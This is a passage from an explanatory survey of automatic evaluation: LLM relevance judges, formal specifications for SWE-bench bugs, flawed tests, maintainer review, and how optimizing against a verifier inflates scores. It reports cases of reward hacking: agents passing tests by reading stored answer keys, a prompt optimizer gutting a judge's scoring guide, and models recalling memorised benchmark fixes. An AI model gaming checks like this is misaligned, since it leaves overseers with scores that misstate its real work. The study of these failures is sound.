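This argument is more general than Proposition 1 but proves less. It shows that no system can score higher than the key, but the key may still rank two systems below that ceiling correctly. Soboroff also predicts that the next generation of models will score lower than the model that wrote the key. That is right, since the older model agrees perfectly with its own key, but it doesn't imply that the key would misrank two newer models.

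The main reply to Soboroff is that language models rank search systems much as people do. For 75 entries in the 2024 task, Upadhyay and colleagues compared human judgments with those of UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade passages. The rank correlation was 0.89, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. They concluded that automatic judgments could replace human ones. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes similar results for Brazilian Portuguese. Language models and people disagreed about individual documents. They still ranked the systems similarly on three measures, but not on two others.

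*Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) offers an explanation. Language models mark many more documents as relevant than people do, but they do this to about the same degree for every system, so the ranking of the systems stays the same.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, reply that the high correlation depends on weak systems that are easy to tell apart. Among the 20 best systems, the correlation fell to 0.51, so UMBRELA and the human assessors disagreed on the order of about a quarter of all pairs. The human assessors ranked UMBRELA's first-place system fifth. Accuracy among the top systems matters most because researchers usually need a benchmark to show that a new system beats the best existing ones.

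Part of this decline may be sampling noise. The best systems have similar scores, and people had judged only 27 of the 301 queries, so a second group of assessors might also have changed the order. But Clarke and Dietz also point to a systematic error. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found that language model judges clearly favor search systems that use language models to rank results. This bias affects some systems more than others, so it can change the ranking.

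Soboroff allows a language model to write the answer key if it has more information about relevance than the systems under evaluation, for instance because its developers trained it on human judgments for the same queries. The study of topic-specific classifiers supports this exception. Its classifiers, trained on 64 to 256 human judgments, filled in missing judgments better than prompted language models did. Those human judgments serve much the same purpose as the reference answers in the solar-cell study. Soboroff warns that the advantage may not last, since a future search system could learn from the same judgments.

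Published agreement rates do not settle whether an AI judge is good enough to produce official scores. The rates for MT-Bench and HealthBench, for example, do not show whether the disagreements favor particular models.

A judge's reported agreement can also depend on labels from another model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a benchmark of code quality in 54 software directories. Senior engineers scored 15 of them on a five-point scale. Wahi then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. A judge's agreement with this benchmark therefore mostly measures agreement with another model, as Wahi acknowledges.

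### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean avoids most of these problems because it checks each step of a formal proof against fixed logical rules instead of relying on an opinion about the answer. Unless the checker has a bug, any statement whose proof it accepts follows from the stated assumptions. However, the formal statement may not match what its author meant.

If a benchmark supplies the formal statements, experts can check each one once and reuse it for every model. In many practical tasks, though, someone first has to translate an informal request into a formal specification. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) did this for 500 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

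In one report, the plotting library matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's boundaries from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires the new boundaries to form a box that contains every point and touches at least one point on each side. With only the first requirement, a program that always returned an enormous box would pass, and with only the second, so would a program that drew its box around a single point.

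To test their specifications, Ma and colleagues required that the original faulty code fail verification, along with most versions of the corrected code with one small error added. AI auditors also searched for faulty programs that the specification would accept and correct ones that it would reject. Ma and colleagues state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal intention. The proofs also apply to a formal model of the program, and only tests and audits connect that model to the Python code that runs.

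Writing the specification was the hard part. When Claude Opus 4.8 had only the bug report and the code, 56% of its specifications passed an audit, averaged over three verification systems. The most common problem, which affected 42.5% of the specifications, was that they covered only part of the required behavior. A program can satisfy such a specification and still have the bug. A panel of AI judges did the audit, so the 56% figure is only as reliable as those judges.

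Supplying a correct specification raised the share of bugs Claude fixed from 85.0% to 95.1%, as measured by the benchmark's tests. Asking Claude to write and verify its own specification did no better than asking it to fix the bug directly. A proof checker can therefore certify a model's work only to the extent that someone has specified the task correctly.

### Test suites for code

In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a bug report and the project's code and writes a patch, a set of changes meant to fix the bug. The benchmark normally counts the bug as fixed if the patched program passes tests that the model has not seen.

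Besides leaving some inputs untested, these tests cover only part of the program. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the bug. A patch can therefore break another part of the program and still pass.

Ma and colleagues measured how often faulty patches pass the tests. Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed on 85.0% of the 500 tasks. For each passing patch, an AI auditor tried to write a new test that the developers' fix passed and Claude's patch failed. Patches for 58.2% of all tasks survived this audit, so the auditor rejected nearly a third of the patches that had passed. The true share of faulty patches could be lower, because a patch can differ from the developers' fix in ways the bug report doesn't rule out, or higher, because the auditor may have missed some faults.

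The tests also reject some correct fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) details the audit mentioned in the previous section. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not ask for.

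Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, well below the 16% that OpenAI's partial audit found.

Flawed tests can also reward a model for remembering the benchmark. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from their descriptions alone. One task required a parameter, `edit_only`, that its description did not mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation because of similar flaws.

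Even perfect tests would not show whether a project would use the code. The research organization METR asked maintainers of three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written patches as they would any contribution. According to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), they would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches did not fix the bug or broke other code, while others worked but did not meet the project's standards for code quality.

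The maintainers' decisions were noisy too. They did not know who had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that the projects had adopted. METR therefore divided the AI patches' acceptance rates by 0.68. The test scores were 34.9 points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher after it.

METR does not interpret the gap as a fundamental limit on what AI agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after review. The newest agent in the study dates from 2025, and later ones may do better. The choice of target quantity still matters a lot, since the same patches got very different scores for "passes the tests" and "good enough to adopt".

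### How optimization widens the gap

The gap tends to grow when developers also use the verifier to improve the model. The simplest way is to generate answers until the verifier accepts one. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier has p = 0.95 and q = 0.9. Before any retries, it passes 475 correct answers and 50 wrong ones out of 1,000, so the pass rate of 52.5% is only 2.5 points too high.

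If the model keeps trying until an answer passes, the pass rate rises to 100%, and 475 out of 525 submitted answers, or 90.5%, are correct. The answers are much better than before, but the pass rate now overstates accuracy by 9.5 points, up from 2.5.

This calculation assumes that all questions are equally difficult. On a question that the model cannot solve, every accepted answer is a false acceptance. If each wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts passes is 88%. More attempts therefore raise the measured score even though the model still cannot solve the question.

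Training can widen the gap further because it changes the answers. A wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces whatever produced it, and q falls. Training also teaches the model to write correct answers in a form the verifier accepts, which raises p. Both changes raise the pass rate relative to the true score. If the verifier was initially too strict, the gap may shrink at first and then grow in the other direction.

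Clarke and Dietz simulated this kind of optimization with the entries from the 2024 TREC task. They used UMBRELA's grades to reorder each system's search results, then scored the reordered results with the same grades. The reordered results were consistently better than the originals according to human assessors. But twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades and only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human grades. Among the top five systems, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.40, which means they disagreed on the order of seven of the ten pairs.

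*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) calls this feedback between the evaluator's assumptions and the design of the systems "circularity". One team in the real task created it deliberately, building its entry around language model grades to show that the automatic evaluation could be exploited. The entry ranked fifth with automatic judgments and 28th with human ones.

Wahi describes more extreme failures from several months of using AI judges to improve prompts automatically. In one case, a program was supposed to rewrite a judge's instructions to bring the judge's code ratings closer to the reference ratings. Instead, it replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, and the judge stopped giving ratings in the expected format. The evaluation software recorded each missing rating as a 3 out of 5. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92,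 and the system adopted the broken instructions.

In another case, agents passed every test by reading stored answer keys, although their true success rate was 68%. Wahi's remedies include running agents where they cannot reach the answers, letting simple mechanical checks overrule the AI judge, and adding test cases that agents can pass only by cheating, so that a perfect score exposes it. The evidence comes from one author's systems, with test sets of 9 to 100 cases, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often.

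### What a random sample of human checks adds

An evaluator can measure the gap by having people check a random sample of outputs. Soboroff suggests this for trained relevance classifiers, where a second round of human assessment could estimate the error rates. The human decisions then serve as trusted labels, and the verifier becomes an ordinary judge with p and q below 1. The evaluator is back to estimating the original target quantity, but the limits on label savings apply again.

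The SWE-bench results show that such a judge may save few labels. Suppose the evaluator treats the audit by Ma and colleagues as the truth and assumes that every patch that failed the tests was faulty, so there are no false rejections. The model score is then 58.2% and the pass rate is 85.0%. The formula for ρ² gives a label-savings factor of about 1.33, so 200 audited patches combined with the test results are as informative as about 265 audited patches alone.

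The label-savings factor is similar when the target is a maintainer's approval. Suppose a model passes the tests on 70% of tasks, and maintainers would accept half of the passing patches and none of the others. The factor is then 1.3.

Since nearly all the uncertainty concerns the patches that pass, the evaluator can save more by reviewing only those. This raises the factors from 1.33 to about 1.56 and from 1.3 to about 1.86. METR's main analysis used this design and counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. To check that assumption, maintainers also reviewed 31 failing patches from 27 tasks and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one task.

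Optimizing a model against the verifier reduces these savings because it removes the variation in the verdicts. In the example with p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, the label-savings factor is about 3.6 when half of the answers are correct. Once the model resubmits until every answer passes, the verdict no longer separates good answers from bad ones, and the factor falls to 1. The evaluator then needs as many human labels as without a verifier.

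A second verifier that was not used to select the answers or train the model that produced them can restore some of the savings. If it also has p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, and its errors are unrelated to the first verifier's, the factor is about 2.2. But the remaining wrong answers are the ones the first verifier missed, and a similar verifier is likely to miss many of them too. If it catches only half of them, the factor is about 1.3.
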